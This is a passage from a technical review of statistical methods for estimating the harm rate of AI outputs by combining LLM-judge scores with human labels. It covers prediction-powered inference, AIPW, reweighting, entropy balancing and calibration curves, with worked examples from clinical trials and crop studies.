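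Setting λ to 1 gives PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. When the pool is much larger than the labelled set, the weight that minimizes the variance is Cov(Y, S) / Var(S), the slope of a regression of human labels on judge scores. Mozer identifies the estimator with this weight as the generalized regression estimator of survey sampling. For a yes-or-no flag, the slope is the harm rate among flagged outputs minus the harm rate among passed ones. For the judge in the running example, that is 15.4% − 0.1%, or about 0.15, and the example's 500 labels give the same value. The tuned estimate is 1.2% − 0.15 × 0.55%, or about 1.1%.

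The table compares four estimates from the same 500 labels. The standard errors are those expected with the running judge at a 1% harm rate.

| Estimator | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.2% | 0.44 points |
| PPI, untuned | 0.65% | 0.98 points |
| PPI++, weight 0.15 | 1.1% | 0.42 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.5% | 1.16 points |

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition for untuned PPI to beat human labels alone. When the labelled share is small, twice the covariance between labels and scores must exceed the variance of the scores, or equivalently, the best weight must be above one half. A judge meets this condition if the harm rate is more than 50 percentage points higher among the outputs it flags than among those it passes. The running judge would do so only in pools with more than about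 5% harm. With tuning, a judge this weak does not make the estimate worse, but grading 100,000 outputs with it reduces the standard error only from 0.44 points to 0.42.

### Precision compared with the Rogan–Gladen correction

The Rogan–Gladen estimate has the largest standard error in the table. Chen and colleagues prove that in large random samples its variance exceeds even that of untuned PPI for every imperfect judge that does better than chance. This is because the formula doesn't use the share of harmful outputs in the labelled set, which in a random audit is direct evidence about the pool's harm rate.

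Chen and colleagues also prove that, for yes-or-no labels and flags, PPI++ with the best weight has the smallest variance that any well-behaved estimator can achieve in large samples without further assumptions. Maximum likelihood without bounds on the error rates achieves the same variance. In their simulations, PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than PPI's. When the judge had 60% sensitivity and specificity, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. The lowest true rate they simulated was 10%, so these results provide little evidence about rare harm.

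They then tried the methods on Chatbot Arena data, estimating how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. They labelled a random tenth of the comparisons, 41 to 49 for each model. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals averaged 27–30 points wide for PPI++, 35–44 for PPI and 76–96 for Rogan–Gladen. An ordinary interval from the same human labels alone would have been about 24 to 26 points wide. The two judges had Youden indices between 0.14 and 0.46, too low for their grades to add much to the human labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a Rogan–Gladen-style correction on MMLU-Pro. The correction needed fewer human labels than direct random auditing in only 6 of 56 pairings of model and judge, even with an ideal split of labels between right and wrong answers.

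Judges that give graded scores leave more room for improvement, because a single slope may fit the relation between score and harm poorly. van der Laan and van der Laan (2026), in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, first fit a curve that converts each score into a predicted outcome, then use the converted scores in the estimator. In large samples, a straight line gives the same precision as PPI++, and a curve that can take any shape, as long as it never falls as the score rises, does at least as well. If the curve is wrong, the estimate is less precise, but the random labels still correct the curve's average error.

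### Unequal chances of being labelled

The evaluator can have experts read more of some kinds of output than others, as long as each output's chance of being labelled is known and above zero. Take the earlier pool in which 10% of outputs are about chemistry, with 5% of those and 0.5% of the rest harmful. Suppose experts label 200 of the 10,000 chemistry outputs and 300 of the other 90,000. On average, they would find 10 harmful chemistry outputs and 1.5 others, which is 2.3% of the labelled sample. But each labelled chemistry output represents 50 in the pool, and each of the others represents 300. Weighting the average counts accordingly gives 500 + 450 = 950 harmful outputs, or 0.95% of the pool, which is the true rate.

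*Augmented inverse-probability weighting* (AIPW) combines these weights with a prediction for every output. If gᵢ is the predicted probability that output i is harmful, πᵢ its chance of being labelled, and Rᵢ is 1 if experts labelled it and 0 otherwise, the estimate is the pool average of

gᵢ + (Rᵢ / πᵢ) × (Yᵢ − gᵢ).

Over repeated draws, Rᵢ / πᵢ averages 1, so the predictions cancel and each term averages Yᵢ, whatever the values of gᵢ. PPI is the special case in which every output has the same chance of being labelled and gᵢ is the judge's score. Van der Laan and van der Laan note that even predicting zero for everything is safe, since the estimate is then the average of the human labels.

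The proof requires that the prediction for an output not use that output's own label. A model fitted to that label will predict it too well, so its errors will look smaller there than they are on other outputs. *Cross-fitting* avoids this by dividing the outputs into groups and predicting each group with a model fitted to the others. The same risk arises if the evaluator rewrites the judge's prompt after looking at the judge's mistakes on the audit sample. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping, and in their analysis of housing prices it made confidence intervals too narrow. Arawjo advises tuning the judge on separate data and counting even informal adjustments to the prompt as tuning.

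Giving outputs unequal chances of being labelled can make the estimate less precise if the evaluator chooses those chances badly. Choi and colleagues grouped a model's answers by its stated confidence and simulated audits with 200 labels. Splitting the labels equally between groups gave a typical error of 4.6 points, compared with 2.5 points when each group got labels in proportion to its size. Very small chances are also risky, because a harmful output that had one chance in 10,000 of being labelled counts as 10,000 harmful outputs if it is labelled.

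Ameur and colleagues used AIPW in the four-agent benchmark where the Rogan–Gladen correction failed. The 95% intervals contained the true success rate 93.9% of the time when every episode had the same chance of being labelled, and 95.0% when uncertain episodes were more likely to be labelled. They also tested whether a panel of three judges could replace the human audit. Without human labels, the panel's estimate depends on the judges erring independently. As the judges' errors became more alike, the estimate's average error rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points. A random human audit of 10% of episodes kept the average error at or below 1 point throughout.

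### Checking the estimate while labels arrive

Evaluators often check the results as labels come in and stop when the answer seems clear. An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate at any one check, but the chance of at least one miss is much higher over many checks. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits, each with a check after every episode up to 3,000. The ordinary interval contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the audits.

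Their alternative can be understood as a betting game. For each candidate harm rate, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets, output by output, that the AIPW terms will average more than the candidate. A second gambler, also starting with one dollar, bets that they will average less. If the candidate is the true rate, both games are fair, and the chance that the gamblers' average fortune ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5%. At any moment, the interval contains every candidate for which that average is still below 20 dollars. Because the 5% limit covers the entire sequence, the evaluator can check the interval at any time, stop whenever they like, and use past results to decide what to label next. In 99.5% of the simulated audits, the interval contained the true rate at every check.

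They were also wider on average than the ordinary interval at the end of the audit. One reason is that each bet must be smaller than the lowest labelling probability, or a single surprising label could bankrupt the gambler, so an audit that labels one output in 200 can place only tiny bets. The guarantee also assumes a constant harm rate. It therefore covers one frozen model on independently drawn tasks, and no longer holds if the developer updates the model partway through the audit.

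### Small labelled samples

The claim that PPI++ never does worse than human labels alone applies to large samples. With few labels, the weight λ is a noisy estimate. In the earlier example, λ is 0.15 because the judge flagged five of the six harmful outputs. If the judge had flagged four, with the total still at 32, λ would have been 0.12, and if it had flagged all six, λ would have been 0.19. Arawjo reports that with 15 to 50 labels, PPI++ can do worse than ignoring the judge.

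Arawjo's Python package evalstats deals with this by pulling the estimated weight towards a more stable value and widening the interval to reflect uncertainty about the weight. It reports no corrected statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each model or condition. He also recommends a judge whose squared correlation with the human labels is at least 0.4, and advises against using one below 0.2.

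The figure of 30 doesn't necessarily apply to rare harms, because about half the items were positive in Arawjo's main simulations with yes-or-no outcomes. At a 1% harm rate, 30 random outputs have a 74% chance of containing no harmful ones. The correlation threshold is more useful because it shows how a judge that seems accurate can be of little help. For the judge in the running example, the squared correlation is only 0.13 in a pool with 1% harm.

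The usual interval, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, also works poorly when the rate is near zero. For the tuned estimate in the example, it runs from 0.2% to 2.0%. Chen and colleagues instead calculate the interval for the log of the odds and convert it back, which here gives 0.5% to 2.5%. If the experts find no harmful outputs, neither method works, because the estimate and its standard error are both zero. The evaluator can then use the labels alone. Finding no harm in 500 random outputs rules out a rate above 0.6% with 95% confidence.

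### When the human labels are wrong

A random audit estimates the share of the pool that the experts would label harmful. If the standard is a careful decision under an agreed protocol but the labels come from one hurried reader, those labels can differ from the standard. Ameur and colleagues list valid human labels among their assumptions, and Choi and colleagues name label noise as a limitation of their main analysis.

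A human reader's errors bias the estimate in the same way as the judge's. Suppose a reader misses 10% of harmful outputs and wrongly marks 1% of harmless ones as harmful. If 1% of the pool is harmful, the reader will correctly mark 0.9% of the pool as harmful and wrongly mark another 0.99%, so the audit will converge on 1.89%, nearly twice the true rate.

Removing most of this error takes little work. In a sample of 500, the reader would mark only nine or ten outputs as harmful, and a panel could review all of them. That would eliminate the false alarms and leave an estimate of 0.9%. To find the missed cases, the panel would also have to check a random sample of the outputs marked harmless and weight any harm it found by the inverse of the sampling probability. This is the same correction as before, with the single reader in place of the judge and the panel in place of the expert.

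Disagreement about what counts as harm is harder to fix. Arawjo notes that PPI can use the average of several raters' labels, but it cannot resolve disagreement among them. If experts split evenly on whether a piece of violent fiction is harmful, the estimate will depend on which experts the evaluator hired, and the confidence interval won't reflect that.

### When experts cannot read part of the pool

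Random labelling also needs access to the whole pool. A company may let an automated judge scan private conversations that no employee is allowed to read. Users may have deleted some outputs before the audit. An unreleased model has no ordinary traffic to sample. Even when the whole pool is accessible, experts may skip outputs that are very long or in a language they don't know, and then the completed labels are no longer a random sample. Song and colleagues stress that if the chance of getting a label depends on the outcome itself, every method they examine is biased, including using human labels alone.

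Comparing the judge's scores on the labelled sample with its scores on the whole pool gives a partial check on whether the sample is representative, and evalstats does this automatically. In the example, the judge flagged 6.4% of the labelled outputs and 5.85% of the pool, a gap of about half a standard error. A rate of 12% among the labelled outputs would have suggested a problem with the selection. But matching rates don't prove that the sample is random, because the experts may have skipped harmful outputs that the judge also missed.

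If the evaluator makes no assumptions about the missing part, the data give only a range for the harm rate. Choi and colleagues derive such a range by assuming first that every unlabelled output is right, and then that every one is wrong. Suppose 10% of the pool cannot be labelled and a random audit finds 1% harm in the rest. Ignoring sampling error, the harm rate for the whole pool could be anywhere from 0.9% to 10.9%. Labelling more of the accessible outputs cannot narrow that range. To narrow it, the evaluator would have to assume that the missing outputs resemble outputs that experts have labelled elsewhere.

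## Reweighting a labelled set that came from somewhere else

When experts cannot label a random part of the pool, an evaluator may still have labels from elsewhere. If exchangeability and overlap both hold, those labels can reveal the pool's harm rate, as in the earlier chemistry example. If h(x) is the probability that a labelled output with features x is harmful, the harm rate is

θ = the average of h(X) over the pool.

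This is the *transport formula*, which Dahabreh and colleagues use to extend the results of clinical trials to patients who didn't take part. From here on, X includes the judge's score along with features such as topic and length.

Suppose the evaluator sorts outputs into three bins by judge score, and no other feature matters.

| Judge score | Share of labelled set | Share of pool | Probability of harm | Pool share ÷ labelled share |
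|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 45% | 50% | 2% | 1.11 |
| Medium | 45% | 30% | 10% | 0.67 |
| High | 10% | 20% | 80% | 2.00 |

In the labelled set, 13.4% of outputs are harmful (0.45 × 2% + 0.45 × 10% + 0.10 × 80%). Weighting the same three probabilities by the pool's proportions gives 0.50 × 2% + 0.30 × 10% + 0.20 × 80% = 20%, the true harm rate. The unweighted figure is too low because high-scoring outputs are half as common in the labelled set as in the pool.

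The judge's score is a useful feature because it depends on the whole text, so it can reflect differences that topic and length miss. If the score is the only feature, exchangeability means the calibration curve is the same in both datasets. Recording more features relaxes that assumption. In the earlier example of a judge that flags both violent fiction and real weapons instructions, also recording whether each output was fiction would make the probability of harm, given both features, the same in both datasets.

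Exchangeability is a stronger assumption for a harm rate than for the effect of a drug. Josey, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Calibration Approach to Transportability and Data-Fusion with Observational Data*, distinguish two versions. To carry over the difference between two treatments, researchers need similar patients to have the same expected difference in both populations. To carry over the average outcome under one treatment, they need similar patients to have the same expected outcome, so they must also account for features that raise or lower the outcome equally under both treatments. A harm rate is an average outcome, so any unrecorded feature that predicts harm and is more common in one dataset than in the other can bias the estimate.

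### Inverse-odds weights

One way to apply the formula is to weight each labelled output by the number of pool outputs it represents. With 1,000 labelled outputs and a pool of 100,000, the labelled set has 100 high-scoring outputs and the pool has 20,000, so each high-scoring labelled output represents 200 in the pool. Each medium-scoring one represents about 67, and each low-scoring one about 111. The weighted share of harmful outputs is again 20%.

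With many features, most combinations are too rare to count, so the evaluator needs a model. They put the two datasets together and fit a model, usually a logistic regression, that predicts which dataset an output came from. If π(x) is the predicted probability that an output with features x came from the labelled set, its weight is the inverse of the odds:

w(x) = (1 − π(x)) / π(x).

For a high-scoring output in the example, π is 100 / 20,100 and the weight is 200, as before. The estimated harm rate is Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where the sums run over the labelled outputs.

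Dahabreh and colleagues point out that this treats the trusted dataset as a survey sample drawn from the target population with unknown probabilities. The evaluator sets those probabilities in a random audit but has to estimate them here, and a wrong model for π(x) can bias the estimated harm rate no matter how many labels there are.

Even with the right model, the weights can make the estimate very imprecise. Dahabreh and colleagues simulated trials of about 200 people from a group of 10,000, in which people who would benefit more from treatment were more likely to take part. The true effect among those who did not take part was about 1, and the unadjusted trial result was too high by 0.89. Inverse-odds weights removed nearly all of that bias, but the estimates had a standard deviation of 1.2. Dividing by the number of people in the target population, instead of by the sum of the weights,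 raised the standard deviation to 2.5. Dividing this way can also produce a harm rate above 100%. Estimates from a regression that predicted each person's outcome had a standard deviation of 0.3, although all the models in these simulations had the correct form.

### Entropy balancing

After inverse-odds weighting, the labelled set's average score or length may still differ from the pool's. *Entropy balancing* removes such differences directly. The evaluator chooses a list of quantities to match, Φ(x), such as an output's length and indicators for its topic and score bin. They then find weights pᵢ for the m labelled outputs that minimize

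Σ pᵢ log(m pᵢ)

subject to three constraints:

- every pᵢ is positive;
- the weights add up to 1;
- Σ pᵢ Φ(Xᵢ) equals the average of Φ(X) over the pool.

The quantity to minimize is zero when all the weights are equal and grows as they become more uneven. The solution is therefore the most even set of weights that gives the labelled set the same averages as the pool. These weights have the form pᵢ ∝ exp(b · Φ(Xᵢ)), where b has one coefficient for each quantity matched. The estimated harm rate is Σ pᵢYᵢ. Statisticians also call these weights *calibration weights*, a term unrelated to the calibration curve.

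Sheng, Sun and Huang (2026), in *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift*, explain when matching averages is enough. Given exchangeability and overlap, the estimate converges on the true rate if either of these equations holds for some choice of coefficients:

- h(x) = c₀ + c · Φ(x), so that the probability of harm is linear in the matched quantities;
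- log w(x) = b₀ + b · Φ(x), so that the logarithm of the true weight is linear in them.

The first condition is enough because weights that match the average of every feature in Φ also match the average of any linear combination of those features, including h. The second is enough because the true weights then have the exponential form that entropy balancing produces, so the method recovers them.

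If neither holds, matching can leave most of the bias. Suppose the three bins in the example have scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the evaluator matches only the average score, which is 0.325 in the labelled set and 0.35 in the pool. After weighting, the labelled set has about 41.6% low scores, 46.7% medium and 11.6% high. Its average score now matches the pool's, but the estimated harm rate is 14.8%, not much better than the unweighted 13.4%. The probability of harm is far from linear in the score, rising by 8 points from the low bin to the medium one and by 70 points from medium to high. The true weights fall from 1.11 to 0.67 and then rise to 2, which an exponential function of the score cannot do. Matching the share of outputs in each bin solves both problems and gives an estimate of 20%.

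Entropy balancing needs only averages from the pool, not individual outputs. Sheng and colleagues developed their methods for cases where privacy rules prevent researchers from sharing individual records. A company that cannot release its users' conversations could publish the share of conversations in each score bin and topic, and an outside evaluator could reweight its own labelled set to match, though only on what the company chose to publish. Sheng and colleagues offer a more flexible model for the weights in such cases, with a test of whether it fits.

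Published averages may also be uncertain. Josey, Berkowitz and colleagues (2020) warn in *Transporting Experimental Results with Entropy Balancing* that treating them as exact leads to too many false positives unless they cover the entire target population. This matters less in judge evaluation because the judge scores every output in the pool.

Matching some features makes the estimate worse. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving trial generalizability using observational studies*, recommend matching features that predict the outcome and leaving out those that only predict who joins the trial. For example, a red team might write all its prompts in one template. If the template has no bearing on harm, matching it would make the weights more uneven without removing any bias.

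Their example is a trial of chemotherapy after lung cancer surgery, with 319 patients who were on average seven years younger than the 15,379 in a national registry. In the trial, chemotherapy reduced recurrence within three years by 8.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.4. Calibration weights based on the registry changed the estimate to 10.5 points, with a standard error of 5.8. Two more flexible versions also modelled the outcome. One gave 13.9 points, with a standard error of 10.6. The other, which matched only features that predicted recurrence, gave 12.2 points, with a standard error of 8.0.

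### Adding a model of harm

An evaluator can combine the weights with a model that predicts how likely each output is to be harmful. If g(x) is the prediction, the augmented estimator is

θ̂ = (average of g(X) over the pool) + Σ wᵢ(Yᵢ − g(Xᵢ)) / Σ wᵢ,

where the sums again run over the labelled outputs. This is the AIPW estimator from random audits, with estimated weights in place of known ones, and the second part is again a correction for the predictions' average error. The prediction could be the judge's own score or a curve fitted to the labels.

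This estimator is *doubly robust*. If exchangeability and overlap hold, it converges on the true harm rate when either the model for the weights or the model for harm is correct. The other model can be *misspecified*, meaning that its assumed form cannot match the truth however much data it has. If the harm model is correct, its errors average zero for every kind of output, so wrong weights do not bias the estimate. If the weights are correct, the harm model's weighted average error in the labelled set equals its average error in the pool, so the correction cancels that error.

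If both models are wrong, the remaining bias is the average over the pool of

(w(x) / w\*(x) − 1) × (h(x) − g(x)),

where w\* is the true weight and both sets of weights have the same total. Suppose that in the three-bin example the estimated weights are 20% too high for high-scoring outputs, and the harm model predicts 70% for them instead of 80%. Using the weights alone gives 23%, and using the predictions alone gives 18%. The augmented estimator gives 20.4%, because multiplying the two errors leaves a much smaller one. When both errors are large, so is their product. Adding a model also does nothing if it repeats what the weights already do. If the evaluator matches only the average score, adding any model that is linear in the score leaves the estimate at 14.8%.

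Josey, Berkowitz and colleagues tested this protection with 1,000 simulated datasets per scenario. When only the outcome model had the wrong form, using it alone gave an average error of −1.44 for a true effect of 8.9, while the augmented estimator and entropy balancing each had an average error of −0.08. When only the model for the weights had the wrong form, inverse-odds weighting had an average error of 0.64 for a true effect of 4.5, while the augmented estimator and entropy balancing had almost no bias. But when the researchers hid one feature that changed the effect, every method had an average error of about 0.2. The true effect was −0.1, so every method's average estimate had the wrong sign.

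Comparing the methods' results is a useful check on the models, but it cannot reveal a missing feature. Dahabreh and colleagues used a study of heart surgery in which some eligible patients had refused randomization. In the trial, surgery lowered ten-year mortality by 3.0 percentage points. For the patients who refused, the estimated reduction was 1.3 points with the outcome model, 1.9 with inverse-odds weights and 1.4 with the doubly robust estimators. The similar results suggested that the choice of model mattered little. But if the patients who refused had differed in some unrecorded way, all the estimates could have been wrong.

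### Using the judge to improve precision

Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, extend PPI++ to labelled sets that differ from the pool. They use the example of a social media company that has staff label comments only from certain accounts, such as those with many followers. The company may want the share of problematic comments among all comments, among the labelled ones or among the unlabelled ones. For the unlabelled ones, the estimator is essentially

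θ̂ = (weighted average of Y over the labelled set) + λ × (judge's average for unlabelled comments − weighted average of S over the labelled set),

with inverse-odds weights. As in PPI++, λ is chosen to minimize the variance. In large samples, the result is at least as precise as using the weighted labels alone, even if the judge is useless.

The judge's grades cannot correct for wrong weights, though, and the proof for unlabelled comments assumes that the company knows each comment's chance of getting a label. An evaluator who reuses an old labelled set has to estimate those chances. Zou and colleagues also analyse estimated chances, but their analysis requires the model of those chances to have the correct form. In their simulations, confidence intervals had close to the intended coverage, and using random noise as predictions neither helped nor hurt the precision of an average. But these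 simulations estimated averages for the labelled and unlabelled data together, used known chances, and gave each of the 50,000 observations at least a 20% chance of getting a label. With 1,000 labels and a pool of 100,000, the average chance is about 1%.

If the evaluator has already used entropy balancing to match the average judge score, the term in brackets is zero, and the judge scores improve the estimate through the weights instead.

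Jung and Yang (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Data Fusion for Treatment Effect Estimation*, work in the opposite direction. They want the effect of a treatment in the small trial's own population, and use a large observational dataset only to estimate it more precisely. The equivalent in judge evaluation would be to estimate the harm rate for the kind of prompts a red team writes, with help from judge scores on ordinary traffic. The evaluator would reweight the traffic to resemble the red-team prompts, and then add to the labelled rate

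ω × (weighted average prediction over the traffic − average prediction over the labelled set),

where ω controls how much the traffic counts. Jung and Yang prove that wrong weights cause a bias of exactly ω times the error in the weighted average prediction. The weights therefore need to get only that one average right, and the method adjusts them until it matches the trial's. What remains is sampling error, which their confidence interval includes. In experiments on synthetic data and two standard benchmarks, their estimators did better than the trial alone, PPI or simply pooling the two datasets.

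This correction can remove only the part of the variance that comes from differences between kinds of subject. In the three-bin example, that part is at most 44% of the variance of the labelled set's harm rate, because the rest comes from variation among outputs with the same score.

Jung and Yang can also set ω to zero and still get an unbiased estimate from the trial. An evaluator who wants the pool's harm rate can't rely on the labelled set alone in this way. In the example, ignoring the pool would give 13.4%, which is correct only for outputs like those in the labelled set.

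### When the labelled set barely covers the pool

The main criticism of reweighting is that it relies most on the kinds of output with the fewest labels. In the three-bin example with 1,000 labels, 100 are on high-scoring outputs, and the standard error is about 1 percentage point. With only 10 such labels, each would represent 2,000 outputs in the pool, and the standard error would be 2.6 points. With only one, the estimate would be about 24% if that output were harmful and 4% if it were not.

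Double robustness gives little protection against this. In *Demystify Doubly-Robust Estimation*, Yang, Thomas and Li (2026) simulated 10,000 studies of 500 people, about 40% of whom received a treatment with a true effect of 1. Their estimator compares treated and untreated people within one study, but it divides by small probabilities, just as an estimator that reweights a labelled set does. The table shows the typical (root mean squared) error.

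| Method | Good overlap | Poor overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust, both models right | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| Doubly robust, only the weights wrong | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Doubly robust, only the outcome model wrong | 0.14 | 2.11 |
| Doubly robust, both models wrong | 0.36 | 1.07 |
| Outcome model alone, wrong | 0.40 | 1.09 |

One correct model was enough when overlap was good, but when overlap was poor, combining a wrong outcome model with correct weights gave a typical error about twice the size of the effect. That was also about twice the error of the wrong outcome model alone. The estimator was still nearly unbiased, with an average error of −0.07, but single estimates were often far off. A wrong model makes its largest errors on unusual cases, and correct weights multiply those errors because few similar cases are available. The typical error rose to 4.06 when only about 10% of people received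 the treatment.

Entropy balancing can fail to find any weights. In simulations by Josey, Berkowitz and colleagues with a trial of 200 people, a target sample of 500 and poor overlap between the two, their preferred version failed in 51% of runs. That version had to match the averages separately for treated and untreated people. A simpler version, closer to what an evaluator would use for a harm rate, failed in about 7.5% of runs.

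When entropy balancing fails in this way, the evaluator can at least see that something is wrong. If the labelled set in the three-bin example had no high-scoring outputs, no set of weights could make them 20% of the total, so entropy balancing would have no solution. Inverse-odds weighting would still give an estimate, by reweighting the low- and medium-scoring outputs to match their relative proportions in the pool. The estimate would be 5%, which is the correct harm rate for the four-fifths of the pool with low or medium scores, but the rate for the whole pool is 20%.

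## Fitting a calibration curve and averaging it over the pool

Reweighting becomes unstable when a few labelled outputs have to represent much of the pool. An evaluator can instead fit a calibration curve to the labelled set, use it to predict the probability of harm for every output in the pool, and average the predictions. If the curve gives outputs with a score of 0.9 a 73% chance of being harmful, each such output in the pool counts as 0.73 of a harmful one. The estimate depends on the curve's shape, which a small labelled set may not be enough to determine. In a paper on crop rotation, Harrison Li works out what the average means when the curve has the wrong shape.

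### Correcting a large biased dataset with a small trial

The idea comes from research on treatment effects. Kallus, Puli and Shalit (2018), in *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding*, start with a large observational dataset in which treated and untreated people may differ in unrecorded ways. They first estimate the treatment's effect for each kind of person without correcting for those differences. They then use a small randomized trial to fit a correction, a linear function of people's features, and add it to the first estimate for every kind of person.

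The effect can vary in complicated ways, because that variation is estimated from the large dataset. Only the error has to be simple enough to estimate from a small trial. If the error is linear in the features, the corrected estimate converges to the true effect for everyone in the large dataset, including kinds of people the trial left out.

Kallus and colleagues tested this on data from a Tennessee experiment that randomly assigned pupils to small or regular classes. They treated a sample of the rural and inner-city pupils as the trial. They made a biased dataset from the other pupils by dropping the higher-scoring half of those in small classes, which made small classes look less effective than they were. The corrected estimates were consistently closer to the experiment's own results than estimates from either dataset alone.

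Kluger, Owen and Lobell (2021), in *Combining randomized field experiments with observational satellite data*, applied a similar correction to crop rotation. They took 180,000 small plots from satellite maps of nine states and estimated how much more maize grew after soybeans than after maize, given the location, year, weather and soil. They expected these estimates to be too low, partly because farmers who rotate their crops probably use less fertilizer, which the satellite data did not record. They then fitted a straight line to the 11 field experiments:

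measured yield gap = a + b × satellite estimate,

with extra terms for differences between sites and years. To test the method, they predicted the results at experimental sites that they had left out of the fit. The typical error was 13% smaller than with the experiments alone and 26% smaller than with the satellite data alone.

Li drops the site and year terms, fits the regression by ordinary least squares, and averages its predictions over the whole region. The regression can use a few chosen functions of the satellite estimate instead of a straight line. The paper's main contribution is to explain what this average estimates, and how precisely, when the true relation does not have the chosen form.

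### From crop yields to judge scores

Li tests no judges, so the version for judge evaluation is a derivation from the paper's formulas. The human label Y takes the place of the measured effect of rotation, and the judge score S takes the place of the satellite estimate. Let ψ(S) be the list of chosen functions, which is (1, S) for a straight line. The evaluator finds the coefficients β̂ that minimize the sum of (Yᵢ − β · ψ(Sᵢ))² over the labelled set. The estimate is

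θ̂ = the average of β̂ · ψ(S) over the pool.

For a straight line with slope b, this is the same as

θ̂ = (average of Y over the labelled set) + b × (average of S over the pool − average of S over the labelled set).

PPI++ uses the same formula when its weight is set to the slope. When the labelled set is a random sample of the pool, Li's method therefore gives the same estimate as the regression estimator from survey sampling. In the earlier random audit with 500 labels, it also gives 1.1%.

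This result requires a constant in the regression. With a constant, least squares makes the line's errors add up to zero over the labelled set. If that set is a random sample of the pool, the errors also average zero over the pool, apart from chance, even if the true relation is curved.

*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) gives an example with a simulated judge that scores on a five-point scale. The judge's average score differed by 0.71 points from the average of the reference scores, which came from GPT-4, and the relation between the two sets of scores was curved. A straight line fitted to 100 randomly chosen pairs of scores brought the average to within 0.08 points of the reference. But adding more pairs stopped improving the line's predictions for single items well before 1,500 pairs. With 1,500, those predictions were off by 0.36 points on average, compared with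 0.32 for a neural network that could fit the curve.

If the labelled set comes from elsewhere, the formula is the same but needs a different justification. The line's errors still cancel over the labelled set, but they may not cancel over the pool, which could have a larger share of outputs for which the line is too low.

Judge scores do have one advantage over satellite data. Li lists three sources of error in the crop estimate: estimating the apparent effect from the satellite data, fitting the regression, and having only a sample of the target region. The first disappears when the judge scores every output directly. The third is small if the pool is large, and disappears if the evaluator only wants the harm rate of that pool. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from fitting the curve to a small labelled set.

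### The projected harm rate

As the labelled set grows, the fitted curve converges on the curve of the chosen form with the smallest mean squared error against the true probabilities of harm, over the kind of outputs in the labelled set. The average of this curve over the pool is the *projected harm rate*. Li's estimator converges on this number, which may differ from the harm rate.

Suppose the low, medium and high bins in the three-bin example have judge scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. The best straight line is then −0.121 + 0.946 × S.

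| Judge score | Share of labelled set | Share of pool | Probability of harm | Straight-line prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 50% | 2% | −2.7% |
| 0.3 | 45% | 30% | 10% | 16.2% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 20% | 80% | 73.0% |

The line is too low at both ends and too high in the middle. In the labelled set these errors cancel, and the predictions average 13.4%, the labelled set's true harm rate. In the pool, the middle bin is less common and the top bin is more common, so the errors no longer cancel. The projected harm rate is 18.1%, below the true rate of 20%.

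More labels do not remove this difference. With 1,000 labels and a pool of 100,000, the standard error is about 1 percentage point. A 95% confidence interval would contain the projected rate about 95% of the time but the true rate only about half the time. With 4,000 labels, the interval would be half as wide and contain the true rate only about 3% of the time.

The projected rate also depends on the numbers assigned to the judge's scores and on the mix of labelled outputs, neither of which changes the harm rate in the pool. If the judge reported the same three bins as 0, 0.5 and 1, the straight line would give 14.8% instead of 18.1%, although the scores would carry the same information. If only 10 of the 1,000 labels were on high-scoring outputs, with the rest divided evenly between the other two bins, the projected rate with the original scores would fall to 13.7%. Its standard error would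 be 1.5 points, compared with 2.6 points for reweighting by bins. The straight line is more precise because it uses the many labels on low- and medium-scoring outputs to help predict the harm rate for high scores, but here those labels lower that prediction to 49%.

A more flexible curve can remove the problem. Fitting a separate level for each bin gives the true 20%, but this is the same calculation as reweighting by bins, so it is just as imprecise when one bin has few labels.

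### The weights behind the curve

If overlap holds, the projected harm rate is a weighted average of the true probabilities of harm, with weights that average 1 over the pool (Li, Proposition 1). In the first version of the example, the weights could be 0.76 for low-scoring outputs, 1.54 for medium and 0.80 for high. The projected 18.1% is therefore the correct harm rate for a slightly different pool, with 38% low-scoring outputs, 46% medium and 16% high.

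These weights come from a more general result. Chattopadhyay and Zubizarreta (2021), in *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference*, show that fitting a linear regression and averaging its predictions amounts to taking a weighted average of the observed outcomes. For a straight-line calibration curve, the weight on labelled output i is kᵢ / m, where m is the number of labels and

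kᵢ = 1 + (Sᵢ − S̄_L) × (S̄_P − S̄_L) / v.

Here S̄_L and S̄_P are the average scores in the labelled set and the pool, and v is the variance of the scores in the labelled set. The weights depend only on the scores, so the evaluator can calculate them before any expert reads an output. If a few weights are very large, the estimate will depend heavily on the corresponding labels.

These weights have the smallest variance of any that add up to one and match the pool's average score. Fitting a line is therefore closely related to entropy balancing, which matches the same average but uses a different measure of how uneven the weights are. With scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, both methods give 14.8%.

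Unlike entropy balancing, regression can give outputs negative weights. Proposition 1 allows this because it shows only that the weights average 1. In Li's simulations with one feature, the weights stayed between 0 and 2 over nearly the whole range of the data. But negative weights arise easily when suspicious outputs are much more common in the labelled set than in the pool. Suppose the labelled set is the same as before, but 95% of the pool has a score of 0.1, 4% has 0.3 and 1% has 0.9. The true harm rate is 3.1%, but the straight-line fit gives an estimate of −1.2%. Each high-scoring labelled output has a kᵢ of about −0.8, so finding more harm among them would lower the estimate.

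A negative harm rate at least reveals the problem. A logistic curve would keep the estimate between 0 and 1, but its shape could also be wrong. Li's theorems wouldn't cover it either, because they apply only to combinations of chosen functions fitted by least squares.

If exchangeability holds, the projected and true harm rates agree in any of these cases:

- The true probability of harm has the chosen form.
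- The scores have the same distribution in the labelled set and the pool, and the curve includes a constant.
- Every output has the same probability of harm, whatever its score.
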